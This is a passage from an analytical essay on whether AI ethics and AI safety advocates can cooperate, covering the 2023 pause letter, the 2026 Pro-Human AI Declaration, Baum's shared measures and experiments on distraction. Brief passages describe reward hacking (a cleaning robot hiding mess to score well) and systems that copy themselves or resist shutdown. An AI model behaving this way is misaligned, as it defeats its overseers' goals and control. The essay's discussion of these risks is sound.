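Some people from the ethics side signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics; Peter Asaro, who teaches media studies at the New School; and Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had written with Stephen Cave about bridging near-term and long-term concerns, also signed, as did the president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had published Baum's column. But the list also includes Musk, three researchers at DeepMind and the chief executive of the AI company Stability AI,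 so an alliance against reckless AI companies had several people from those companies among its most visible members.

"Stochastic Parrots" replied to the letter on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023). The statement agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which the paper had proposed in 2021, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust the products too much and shifts blame from the builders to the machine. It also called longtermism a dangerous ideology and criticized the letter for addressing none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands.

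The two texts have more in common than this tone suggests.

| | The pause letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Main danger** | An uncontrolled race to build systems that nobody understands or can control | What companies do to people with the systems they already have |
| **Who must not decide** | Unelected technology leaders | The same leaders, and also academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money |
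| **Role of the companies** | To stop training for six months and write safety protocols with independent experts | To obey rules that protect people's rights and interests |
| **Synthetic media** | Watermarks and systems that show where media came from | The same |
| **Responsibility for harm** | Legal liability | Builders answer for what their products put out |
| **Training data** | No demand | Companies must document and disclose it |

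The letter's signatories did ask about propaganda and proposed a remedy for some of it, so the complaint that the letter addressed none of the present harms is too strong. The rest of the complaint is better supported. The signatories wrote nothing about the workers who filter disturbing outputs or the artists whose work companies use without payment, and the reply called for hearing from both groups.

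Both sides named the AI companies, but the alliance failed because the critics did not believe the institute opposed those companies. They called it "a longtermist organization" aligned with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted one of them, Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that the letter's priorities benefit "the supporters of FLI". The letter also left room for this suspicion by treating the laboratories as partners in writing the safety rules.

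Roytburg and Miller later wrote that the safety and ethics communities share a critique of unconstrained AI, and cited both communities' "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as evidence. The two texts don't show such broad support. Winfield and Asaro show that the letter had some support among people who work on ethics, but four of the field's best-known authors publicly rejected its argument within days, although the institute had cited them. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people came from each community. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) conceded that not every signatory fully agreed, and that pranksters or people with worse motives had added some false names before publication.

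In the same sentence, Roytburg and Miller also cite the founding of independent laboratories as evidence for the shared critique. One of the two laboratories they name is DAIR, which published the reply. DAIR is good evidence that ethics researchers oppose the unconstrained spread of AI, but also that many of them did not support this way of opposing it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Three years later the same institute tried again with different allies. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a January meeting in New Orleans, and the institute released it on 4 March. Members of the coalition wrote it over several workshops before they met to ratify it, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

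The endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen, Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the pause letter, were also endorsers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who had founded the AI Now Institute with Kate Crawford, joined from the ethics side. Having Whittaker and Russell on one list is close to what Baum hoped for in 2017.

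The preamble names the opponent more sharply than the pause letter did. According to the preamble, companies are in a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions, then in most jobs, and this concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". In the press release, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, spoke of "a handful of billionaires". The complaint about the concentration of power had appeared in almost the same terms in the 2023 reply.

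The preamble also condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and the document links to "The Merge", a post on the blog of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2023 DAIR had placed the institute itself in roughly that fringe. The institute had now opposed the fringe in writing, though it is hard to tell from outside whether it had changed its views or only its emphasis. According to a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organisers deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Altman and Musk. This is a weak source, but the claim fits the published names. If it is true, the institute had dealt with the most damaging doubt of 2023, which was about whose side it was on.

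The declaration has 33 principles under five themes. (TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* gives 34, but the institute's own text and press release agree on 33.) The themes do not follow the old factions, so any sorting by faction is a matter of judgement. This is a plausible one for the main items:

| Who has most reason to want it | Principles |
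|---|---|
| **Futurists** | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it; an off-switch for powerful systems; no systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown; no irreversible loss of humanity's options |
| **Presentists** | No AI monopolies; a right to delete personal data, including from training sets; labels on AI-generated content; tests of chatbots for harm to mental health before release; professional duties of care for AI used in medicine, law and finance |
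| **Both** | Legal liability for developers; independent safety standards; honest claims about what systems can do; a way to establish why a system caused harm and who is responsible; no undue company influence over the rules |
| **Families and faith groups** | Protection of family bonds and faith communities; protection of children's development; no legal personhood for AI |

Some principles could attract several groups at once. One would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems" or for "catastrophic harm", which covers the worries of both parents and futurists. The principle on honest claims responds to the old complaint about hype. Another, that AI should not claim experiences it lacks, partly addresses the 2023 critics' objection to treating language models as minds.

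The coalition's principles do not mention the workers who filter outputs, or racism, sexism or any other kind of discrimination, which was Crawford's main subject in 2016. Perhaps no statement that both Bannon and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals would endorse was going to include racial bias in sentencing software, and the published material does not show whether anyone proposed it. A presentist who cares mostly about discrimination would find less in the principles than one who cares mostly about monopoly or privacy.

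The declaration did better than the pause letter at bringing together people who disagree, but its wording made this easier. Signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, which doesn't commit them to any single principle. The institute could also draw on three more years of public irritation with AI. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters felt worse about AI, on balance, than about the immigration enforcement agency ICE. It is impossible to know how much of the declaration's success came from choosing a better opponent.

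It is also doubtful that the declaration reconciled Baum's factions. Most of the organisations behind it are unions, churches and advocacy groups, which were never part of the quarrel between AI experts. The press release names nobody who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" among the endorsers. In autumn 2026 Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quoted Emily Bender, who co-wrote that paper, criticising how news coverage of the extinction debate constructs expertise. The article added that "boosters" and "doomers" differ less than people suppose because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. For critics who share that view, a coalition against the superintelligence race concedes too much by taking superintelligence seriously. Their objections are more than tactical, and some of them would refuse to join on principle.

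### How many allies are too many

In September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, called for strict limits on AI development at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. They agreed about the companies but disagreed about policy, including how to deal with China. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a complete ban on Chinese access to American AI technology.

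Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* explains why such trouble is likely to recur. To win over a discontented labour movement, safety advocates have to sound sceptical of technology and friendly to restrictive labour policy. That may discredit them with officials who want to prevent an AI disaster but fear importing "left-wing decelerationist" ideas. The advocates could choose one ally and lose the other, or let different groups court each. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leicht had earlier argued against building an AI safety movement, predicting that reductive slogans would take over a broad movement and leave it with unworkable proposals. The article itself found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities fighting a data centre and researchers writing reports on the singularity.

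The case for the big coalition starts with how little support the safety community has had on its own. Transformer's article on "normies", its word for people outside the AI world, describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. For years the safety community had preferred long blog posts and closed meetings with officials to public campaigning. Transformer argues that this left a gap that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled. A former Biden administration official had told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as near-leftists, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Transformer argues that worries about jobs and surveillance could bring in far more people, some of whom would come to care about losing control of AI as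 well.

Some experimental evidence supports leading with worries other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, reports a trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and researchers measured their willingness to act afterwards. Human extinction was the least mobilising subject, scoring 14 out of 100. Saying that one would act is very different from acting, but the post adds that the biggest protest by PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction, had drawn about 300 people in London the month before.

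In autumn 2026 polling figures from David Shor, which Zvi reproduces, 80 percent of American voters thought widespread job losses were likely within ten years, and 64 percent thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. With majorities that large, many voters must hold both worries, so the split between AI experts doesn't seem to run deep among the public. But AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues by importance to voters, even after Coxon's resignation had sharply raised its standing.

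That ranking bears on an argument about partisan allies. Many safety advocates fear that if prominent figures on one side take up their cause, the other side will turn against it. In the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) disagrees, arguing that a politician who embraces a popular cause benefits without harming it. garrison's example is Sanders, whose opposition to Flock cameras won approval from right-wingers who could not stand him. garrison limits the claim to issues as popular and prominent as AI regulation is now. AI regulation is certainly popular, but if it stays 22nd on the list, most voters may still be taking their opinion on it from their party, which would make the advocates' fear reasonable.

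Meanwhile, organisers have been recruiting on the right. In November 2026 Shapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, interviewed Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a married couple with long experience of conservative campaigns, who were bringing Republicans, parents and faith leaders into the fight against AI catastrophe. Shapira doubted that piecemeal laws and protests against data centres would lead to controls on superintelligence quickly enough. The Steinhausers replied that these efforts build the coalition that could pass such controls.

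## Measures that both sides can support

Baum proposed norms, research and policies that presentists and futurists could each support for their own reasons. The two sides would not have to settle whose aim matters more because, he wrote, "either position yields the same prescriptions". He added that the best of these measures "require no compromise or other sacrifice".

### An idea from climate policy

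Baum had first made the argument about catastrophes in general, in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015). He accepted the moral case for protecting people who may live thousands or millions of years from now, but doubted that it would move many people. He cited a study in which people discounted lives saved twenty years later at 25 percent a year, and lives saved a century later at 8 percent a year. At those annual rates, one life saved today counts as much as about 87 lives saved in twenty years, or about 2,200 saved in a hundred. Anyone who discounts this steeply will give almost no weight to the far future.

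Baum therefore looked for other reasons to take the same precautions. One is that many catastrophes could happen soon, so people alive today would benefit from preventing them. Another is what climate researchers call "co-benefits", an action's benefits besides its main goal. A more efficient building, for instance, produces fewer emissions and also saves its owner money. Baum added "mainstreaming", a term from disaster management for fitting a precaution into something people already do, as when a coastal town considers storm surges in its ordinary planning.

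Baum's example of pandemics most closely resembles the dispute about AI. Experts disagree about how severe a pandemic could be and whether one could affect the far future. Baum thought this debate was largely irrelevant, because public health agencies respond to outbreaks of every size and improving their response is worthwhile whoever is right.

His suggestions for AI were less developed. Governments often find it useful to regulate several technologies at once, so concern about other technologies could lead to a framework that also covers AI. Engineers might also design an AI to be "friendly" to humanity, and people who don't fear AI might want one because it could help with other problems. This second suggestion assumes that someone can build such a system with enough confidence, which many futurists doubt.

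Baum also said the method doesn't work for precautions that require such large sacrifices that perhaps only the far future could justify them. One of his examples was giving up a dangerous technology altogether. AI might solve many social problems, so abandoning it would be a great loss. Futurists who want to stop the development of superintelligence are asking for something close to this, and they can't expect to persuade people mainly by pointing to co-benefits.

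For his purposes, people's motives didn't matter as long as they acted. That is reasonable for insulation and vaccines, but presentists in the AI dispute did care about their allies' motives. For example, "Stochastic Parrots" was written by presentists who rejected a letter that included some of their own demands.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum distinguished two ways a measure can serve both sides. Some measures improve near-term AI and also today's discussion of long-term AI. If computer scientists and officials talk to each other more, for example, they will talk more sensibly about both. Other measures improve near-term AI now and long-term AI eventually, through design methods or institutions that last. This second kind favors presentists, who benefit immediately, while futurists benefit only if the method or institution survives. Baum claimed only that the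 practical steps are "often (though not always)" the same for both sides.

### Norms among researchers

Baum's first measure was to make concern for society a normal part of AI research. He borrowed this aim from Stuart Russell, who wanted concern for a system's objectives and their consequences to become part of "how practitioners define what they do". Baum thought advocates would usually do better to persuade many researchers together than one at a time.

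In *Transcript*, an August 2016 conversation with Dario Amodei that Conn (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute, Baum described the attitude he hoped to change. When he was an engineer, he used to raise social issues with his colleagues, who would listen politely and then tell him to get back to work. He contrasted this with Russell's observation that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, without adding that the bridges should stay up.

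Presentists would gain from such a norm immediately, because more researchers would work on discrimination, military robots and the safety of medical AI. Baum thought it would often help to lead with these near-term issues. Futurists would gain later, in one of two ways. The norm might still be in place when today's long-term AI becomes near-term, and researchers would then apply it to the new systems. Or some researchers who had begun to think about ethics might come to care about future generations, as many futurists did.

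Both routes could fail. In support of the first, Baum pointed out that norms against slavery, racism and sexism have lasted, although he acknowledged in a footnote that all three evils persist. A professional norm in a young and very well-paid industry may not last as well. In his conversation with Amodei, he mentioned that Facebook had replaced its motto "move fast and break things" with one about stable infrastructure, but a company can also reverse such a change.

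The second route depends on what people conclude when they reflect on ethics. Some will conclude that future generations matter most, and others that they should first help whoever is worst off today. Baum said only that futurists would gain "some portion" of the new recruits, which seems fair.

He also assumed that researchers who try to benefit society usually succeed, which he thought was quite reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic make this less obvious. Both were founded partly because of worries about dangerous AI, and whatever good they have done, they became competitors in the race that many safety advocates want to slow.

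Amodei was not convinced that everyone needed to share the norm. He told Baum he had no great objection if some researchers, perhaps even most, just wanted to make a better speech system and left the social effects to others. He said that research depends on specialisation, and that what mattered was whether enough people in the field worked on its social effects. He thought too few had done so a year earlier, but that the number was rising. Baum was less confident that researchers would move to where the field most needed them.

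If Amodei was right, a large body of specialists could be enough for the field, and creating one is easier than changing everyone else's mind. It would also leave most intellectualists alone.

By 2020 many AI organisations had published ethical principles, and Baum noted that these were often general enough to apply to both near-term and long-term work. But Stix and Maas reported the complaint that such principles are hard to put into practice and can appear to show agreement while hiding disputes about what they require.

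### Technical research

Ariel Conn watched all four White House meetings on AI in 2016 and noticed that the researchers who insisted on short-term issues often worked on control, transparency and bias, all of which matter for advanced AI too. Conn thought Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars missed this. She asked why people wouldn't solve overpopulation on Earth now, if they could, and spare Mars the problem.

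Baum's example of research with this double use was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which described five ways a machine-learning system might do unintended harm. Most such systems learn by improving their score on an "objective function", a formula that measures their performance. A speech recogniser, for instance, may be scored on the share of words it transcribes correctly. Harm can follow if engineers choose the wrong formula, if they choose a good one but can't apply it often, or if the system makes mistakes while it is still learning.

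Amodei explained the five problems to Baum with the example of a cleaning robot:

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative side effects** | The formula leaves out things that people care about | It knocks over a vase because its only reward is for moving a box |
| **Reward hacking** | The system finds a way to score well without doing the job | It gets points for seeing no dirt, so it shuts its eyes or hides the mess in a closet |
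| **Scalable oversight** | People can't check every decision | It must guess whether its owner still wants an old concert ticket |
| **Safe exploration** | The system tries something dangerous in order to learn | It puts a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| **Distributional shift** | The system meets conditions unlike those it learned from | It learned to clean factories and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office |

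The last problem had already caused a notorious failure, when Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. Amodei attributed this partly to training pictures that mostly showed white people. He said the software should have detected that the image was unfamiliar and treated its label as uncertain. Engineers who solved this problem would reduce one kind of racist error, which is a presentist concern, and learn how to make any system more cautious with inputs unlike its training data.

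On the futurist side, Amodei said that the same faults in an AI more powerful than people could lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. Baum gave a similar pair of examples in his *Bulletin* column. A military drone programmed to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence designed to trade stocks should not physically attack people. In both cases, a machine pursues one goal and does damage its designers never wanted.

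Amodei told Baum that the paper's reception had been "extremely positive", more so than he expected. The press liked its practical tone. People who worried about long-term risk also approved, although Amodei disagreed with them about tactics because he preferred problems that researchers could test on real systems. Even Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about long-term risk, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought such sceptics had mostly objected that long-term risk was too vague to work on. Ng had made the same complaint about evil AI, and the paper gave researchers problems they could work on.

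This is one author's account of his own paper's success, ten weeks after it appeared. But Etzioni's praise is more interesting because his article arguing that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat came out less than three weeks after Conn published the conversation. He had supported the research without changing his mind about the danger, which is what an overlapping measure is supposed to allow.

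Amodei still held this view a year later. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blog post summarising an interview with him, he thought the most valuable safety research also has substantial value for solving present problems, and that researchers can do it in the same way as other machine-learning research.

For futurists, the weak point is that lessons from current systems may not apply to later ones. If Goertzel and Ng were right that human-level AI needs very different methods, a fix for reward hacking in a cleaning robot might be useless for a superintelligence. Stix and Maas thought that few people held this objection deeply and that current research might stay useful for longer than critics assumed. Amodei said only that he hoped work on present problems would "shed light" on later ones.

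Presentists have a different reason to hesitate. The five problems are all accidents, in which a system does something its designers did not intend. Sentencing software may do exactly what a court ordered and still be unjust because the court's past decisions were unjust. Amodei seems to have recognised the difference, since he mentioned fairness and economic effects as separate subjects that interested some of his colleagues and did not suggest that work on unintended harm would address them.

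A second reason applies to anyone who wants AI companies to slow down. The robot in the table could avoid throwing away anything valuable by asking its owner about every object, but Amodei pointed out that nobody would buy such a robot. Research on oversight would let it ask less often and still behave well, making it both safer and something people would buy. This research can therefore help presentists, futurists and the companies, and people who regard the companies as the opponent may see the benefit to them as a drawback.

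### Policy

Government expertise was the most modest of the three parts of Baum's third measure. In 2016 Baum complained that governments had little capacity to make sensible AI policy. Computer scientists had less of a tradition of working with government than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers did, many people in the industry held the libertarian view that less regulation is always better, and companies paid far more than the state. He warned that this could hurt the industry too, because officials who don't understand a technology may impose harsh restrictions where none are needed.

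Work on near-term policy would help to fill this gap. Legal scholars who study robots or self-driving cars have to learn some technical details, and agencies that regulate these technologies have to hire people who already know them. Baum recommended permanent posts as well as temporary fellowships of the kind that two American scientific and engineering organisations already ran. Officials who understood machine learning could examine systems that concern presentists, such as sentencing software, and would already be in government when the more powerful systems that concern futurists arrived.

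The benefit to futurists depends on whether those people stay and their knowledge remains relevant. Someone who can measure racial bias in a court's software has begun to understand AI, but would still have much to learn before judging whether a very capable system might escape control.

Baum's second proposal was to write rules in general terms, because lawmakers fear that technology will change faster than they can legislate. Drawing on a suggestion from the legal scholar L. B. Moses, he gave the example "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Such a rule could apply to a medical program today and to a superintelligence later, but somebody still has to decide which design is more beneficial. Suppose a hospital can buy either a diagnostic program that is more accurate on average or one that works equally well for every ethnic group. The rule does not settle which it should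 buy, so lawmakers who agree on the wording leave that disagreement to a judge or a regulator.

A liability rule could be more definite. Baum raised the subject with Amodei in connection with the gorilla labels. The programmers plainly did not intend the insult, so a law that punishes only intentional harm would not apply to them, and he expected more cases like it. Legislators could instead make developers pay for harm whether or not they intended it. This would give presentists a remedy for people whom AI has already injured, and it would give companies a reason for caution, which futurists would like. Futurists would still want other measures, since nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

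The third proposal was to create lasting institutions. A regulator that starts by overseeing biased software and dangerous cars could still be there decades later, with its staff, budget and legal powers, when somebody builds human-level AI. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* relies on many policy institutions being durable. But durable institutions also preserve their founders' choices. If legislators design an agency to handle consumers' complaints about finished products, it may have no power over a company that is training a dangerous system in private. Futurists would then have helped to build an agency that fills the role of AI regulator without protecting people from such systems.

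### What joining in costs

Shared measures require "no compromise or other sacrifice" in the sense that nobody has to support a measure they dislike. But people who put effort into a shared measure can't also put that effort into their favourite one.

Suppose that presentists and futurists can choose among three measures, which they value as follows:

| Measure | Value to presentists | Value to futurists |
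|---|---|---|
| **A**: an inquiry into biased sentencing software | 10 | 1 |
| **B**: research on controlling superintelligence | 1 | 10 |
| **C**: outside audits of powerful AI systems | 6 | 6 |

Each side has one unit of effort, perhaps a year of one expert's time. If they work separately, presentists put theirs into A and futurists put theirs into B. Both measures go ahead, and each side gets 10 + 1 = 11.

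Now suppose the two sides work together on C. The first unit is worth 6 to each side. The second is worth only half as much, because the first auditor has already found the most obvious faults, so each side gets 6 + 3 = 9. Both sides like C and neither has given up a principle, but each is 2 points worse off than if they had worked separately. Working together would be better only if the second unit kept more than five-sixths of the first unit's value.

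Each side would also be tempted to leave the shared work to the other. If futurists work on C while presentists stay with A, presentists get 10 + 6 = 16 and futurists get 1 + 6 = 7.

The result changes if a measure needs two units to succeed and achieves nothing with one. The two sides then get nothing if they work separately, but each gets 6 if they work together on C. (The second unit doesn't add a further benefit here, because the measure wouldn't work without it.) Neither side can now do better by switching to its favourite, which would fail with only one unit.

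Instead of backing C, the two sides could take turns, both backing A this year and B the next. Each would get 10 in one year and 1 in the other, an average of 5.5. C is slightly better than that, but if it were worth only 5 to each side, they would do better to trade favours this way. Baum regarded trading favours as a normal part of politics, although it requires each side to trust that the other will still be there next year.

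Cooperation is worthwhile when joint support changes the outcome, which is more likely for some of Baum's measures than for others. A second group of supporters may decide whether a bill passes. Norms probably work in a similar way, since a habit becomes normal only after many people have adopted it. Most research doesn't depend on joint support, because one team can study reward hacking while another measures bias, and both will learn something. Joint research makes most sense where a problem needs both kinds of expertise.

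How much the two sides give up also depends on what they contribute. They can sign the same petition in an afternoon and go back to working on A and B. Contributing a grant or a member of staff is a real sacrifice, and Baum's phrase is too optimistic about such contributions.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Others developed Baum's idea over the next few years. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against seeing the two sets of issues as disconnected. They wrote that researchers who care about the long term should look at present issues, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. Researchers who care about the present could use the long-term researchers' broad forecasts and contingency planning.

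This is closer to an exchange than to a shared measure, since each side supplies something the other lacks. Futurists can accept it more easily because they need only believe that the present influences the future. Presentists have to believe that the forecasts are reliable, so critics who regard predictions about superintelligence as hype will not want more of them.

Stix and Maas offered a more general defence of such measures. They took from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Their main historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which such agreements helped make possible. In their view, the method suited cases where people urgently need to act and are unlikely to resolve their deeper disagreement in time. They thought both conditions held for AI policy, though they admitted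 that others might dispute this.

They suggested several subjects for such agreements:

- Norms about publishing research that others could misuse. Some people would want these to protect vulnerable groups or prevent crime and misinformation, and others because they fear the open release of advanced AI.
- Limits on military AI, where activists and lawyers from both sides, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together for years.
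- Protection against disinformation, since a society that can't tell what is true will handle every kind of AI badly.
- Restrictions on systems that covertly shape what people see and believe. Presentists object to surveillance and manipulation by companies, while some futurists fear that one group could use such tools to fix its values in place for good.

The last pair is the most striking because a single transparency rule might address both worries, even though they differ so much in scale.

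Stix and Maas assumed that a community has much more influence on policy when it presents a united front, as in the second version of the invented example, where divided efforts fail. They supported this assumption with cases from earlier technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, which Stix and Maas thought might have reduced their influence. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, and scientists' shared opposition to missile defences helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

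Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, though they can illustrate one. The biologists were also setting rules for their own laboratories, and the opponents of missile defence already shared a specific policy goal, whereas presentists and futurists would first have to find one.

Stix and Maas themselves described dangers in this method. If partners have never discussed their reasons, their agreement may end without warning. They may also stop talking too early and miss a policy that both would have preferred. Worst of all, they may agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible AI development, without arguing honestly or producing a policy. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements on specific actions, such as certifying AI products with named safety tests.

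Recent statements leave room for an agreement of that kind. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which concentrates on present and near-future problems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence receive outsized attention "while highly capable models already demand urgent governance". The Future of Life Institute gave different reasons for urgency in its 2026 declaration, but both organisations want governments to regulate some of the same models.

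A legislator could try to use this overlap by requiring companies to test such models before release, without saying whether the models are steps towards superintelligence. The difficulty would be choosing the tests. A futurist would want examiners to check whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown, and a presentist would want to know whether it discriminates or leaks personal data. If the examiners had enough money to run all these tests, the two sides would have little to argue about, but otherwise the examiners would have to decide which tests come first.

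## Whether concern about one kind of risk displaces the other

Examiners who can't run every test on an AI model have to choose between the tests futurists want and those presentists want. People who make the distraction claim think the whole field faces a similar choice because, as Roytburg and Miller describe the argument, talent, funding and attention are all limited.

If that is right, Baum was asking presentists to help a competitor. Suppose a campaign about existential risk leads newspapers to print ten more articles on that subject in a month. Coverage of present harms might respond in any of these ways:

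| Articles on present harms | Explanation | Effect on presentists |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fewer | Newspapers have a fixed amount of space for AI | They lose whatever futurists gain |
| No change | The new articles replaced something unrelated to AI | None |
| A few more | Readers who worry about one danger from AI become curious about others | They gain too |

If the middle row is correct, that would be enough for a truce. Baum assumed something like the bottom row. He wrote that presentists and futurists who care about society can "benefit from each others' advocacy", and that when more researchers want to help society, "a rising tide lifts all boats".

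### Baum's advice to start with the present

Baum advised leading with near-term AI because researchers and policymakers were already more interested in it. An engineer can worry about biased software or the safety of self-driving cars without believing that more speculative kinds of AI will be built. Baum expected long-term aims to benefit too, partly because ethical reflection would lead some researchers to care about future generations. He also thought a norm of caring about society might last, as academia's growing respect for interdisciplinary work has.

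Both of these routes lead from concern about present AI to concern about future AI. Baum claimed that each side gains from the other, but he argued for only half of that claim, because he didn't describe how someone who starts out worried about superintelligence might end up working on sentencing software.

His paper also contains two examples of displacement. He cites work by Selin on nanotechnology, where a "mainstream" majority sought attention and funding for existing technology at the expense of its long-term potential. He also observes that economic growth commonly overshadows global warming as a public issue. In both cases the near-term subject displaced the distant one, which ought to worry a futurist considering his advice.

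Presentists have a different reason to be wary of the plan, which seems to use present harms to recruit people. It treats a defendant whom software has misjudged as a way to interest engineers in future risks, and futurists might lose interest in the defendant if they found a faster way to recruit engineers. Some campaigners do write about present harms in this way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises the safety community that "you don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones", and calls present harms the "entry point" to a fuller understanding of AI.

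The best reply is that a mixed motive doesn't make the work less beneficial. If more engineers check medical software for errors, patients are safer, whether or not those engineers think about superintelligence. Baum also published his reasoning, so nobody who accepts the help has been tricked. But this reply works only while futurists choose projects that presentists would have chosen anyway. If futurists choose which harms to work on by how well they attract recruits, they may neglect the most damaging ones, and presentists would then have good reason to feel used.

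### Managing both risks at once

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo responded that time and attention should go to privacy, bias and effects on society and the environment, because these are "actually happening". AI researcher Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited.

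Sætra and Danaher (2023) recounted these reactions in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* and replied that anyone who manages risk for a living would find them strange. Risk managers deal with very different risks at the same time, including unlikely ones. They define a risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence, and they often plot risks on a chart of likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively placed runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and the environmental harm from data centres at high likelihood and medium or low impact. They said that a proper assessment might place any of these elsewhere.

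A manager then follows two principles. "Proportionality" means matching the effort to the size of the risk, and "alignment" means choosing responses that fit together. Sætra and Danaher give the example of a chemical company that uses a lot of energy and carbon. One executive worries about a spill, and another about whether the business can survive in its present form. Competent leaders accept that both are right, so they prepare for spills and plan a long-term change in how the company operates.

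The method also separates recognising a risk from spending money on it. A manager can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Presentists therefore have one less reason to refuse to discuss the risk that AI might one day threaten humanity, because they could admit that it exists and still argue that society should tolerate it for now.

But the chemical company has a single board that sees all its risks and divides one budget, while no such board oversees foundations, newspapers and parliaments. Sætra and Danaher acknowledged that public or regulatory attention might be scarce, and that if so it might even be "morally right to suppress certain approaches". They left both sides to settle that question by discussion. Their argument shows that a sensible institution could handle both kinds of risk, but not whether existing institutions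 do.

Proportionality also requires some agreement about probabilities, and much of the dispute is about these. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that doubts about the likelihood of a future catastrophe may make it relatively more attractive to work on other problems, including poverty, climate change and present harms from AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies this reasoning, arguing that none of the developments that would have to precede a superintelligence disaster had occurred after sixty years, so governments should prioritize lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power. That conclusion rests on the record as of December 2025 and has to change if the record does. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a middle position, arguing that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on urgent risks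 while accepting that protection against existential ones will become necessary.

Someone who thinks extinction from AI is practically impossible will consider any money spent on preventing it wasted, even if the money would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Evidence about displacement won't change that person's mind. It matters more to people who think both dangers are real and fear that work on one is taking resources from work on the other.

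### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The most direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

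In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each outcome, and called this measure "capability". They later suspected that the question mixed up two judgements, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

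The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will turn up some differences by chance, so they corrected their p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Corrected p-value |
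|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential risks** | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
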